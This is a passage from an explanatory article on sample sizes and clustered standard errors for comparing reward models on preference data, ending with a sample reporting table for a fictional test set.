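If the judgments come in clusters, the developer multiplies the result by the design effect:

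n = (2.63/δ²) × design effect

With six judgments per prompt and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 2.5, and the study needs about 1,826 judgments on 304 prompts. This assumes that the developer adds new prompts and keeps six judgments for each. If the number of groups is fixed, it may be impossible to reach the target. For instance, 25 annotators with a ρ of 0.05 can provide at most 500 effective judgments, fewer than the 731 needed.

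Detecting a 55 percent win rate requires about 1,051 independent judgments. In the paper's worst case, where all the judgments fall in one cluster, a ρ of only 0.001 puts this target out of reach however many judgments are collected. With the same ρ but six judgments per prompt, about five extra judgments in total would be enough.

The rule also works for comparing two reward models if we count only the rows on which exactly one of them is right. In the earlier comparison, the first model won 240 of 420 such rows, or 57.1 percent. That is a margin of 0.071 over one half, so the test needs about 515 of these rows. They make up 14 percent of the test set, so the total needed is about 3,700 independent rows. A design effect of 2 for prompts raises this to about 7,400 rows from more than 1,200 prompts. The fictional test set is therefore too small to detect a two-point gap reliably, even if annotators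 make no difference.

### What to report

Miller suggests reporting the number of clusters beside the number of questions. For comparisons, Miller also suggests reporting the difference between the models, its standard error and confidence interval, and the correlation between the models' scores. Preference data need a few more details because a single row often belongs to several kinds of groups. The table shows what a developer could report when comparing the 82 and 80 percent models.

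| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rows | 3,000 |
| Clusters of each kind | 500 prompts, 25 annotators, 10 sources |
| Largest cluster of each kind | 6 rows per prompt, 120 per annotator, 300 per source |
| Weighting | Every row counts equally |
| Target population | New prompts and annotators, same 10 sources |
| Method | Paired differences, two-way clustering by prompt and annotator, multiplier for 25 annotators |
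| Result | 2.0 points, plus or minus 2.5 |

The largest clusters should have their own line because an average can hide one annotator who labeled a fifth of the rows. If the developer doesn't know the number of annotators, the last line should give a range of intervals. The most useful addition would be a file with each model's outcome on every row and coded IDs for prompts, annotators and sources. Anyone with a new reward model could then run it on the same rows and calculate a paired interval, which they can't do from a published accuracy alone.
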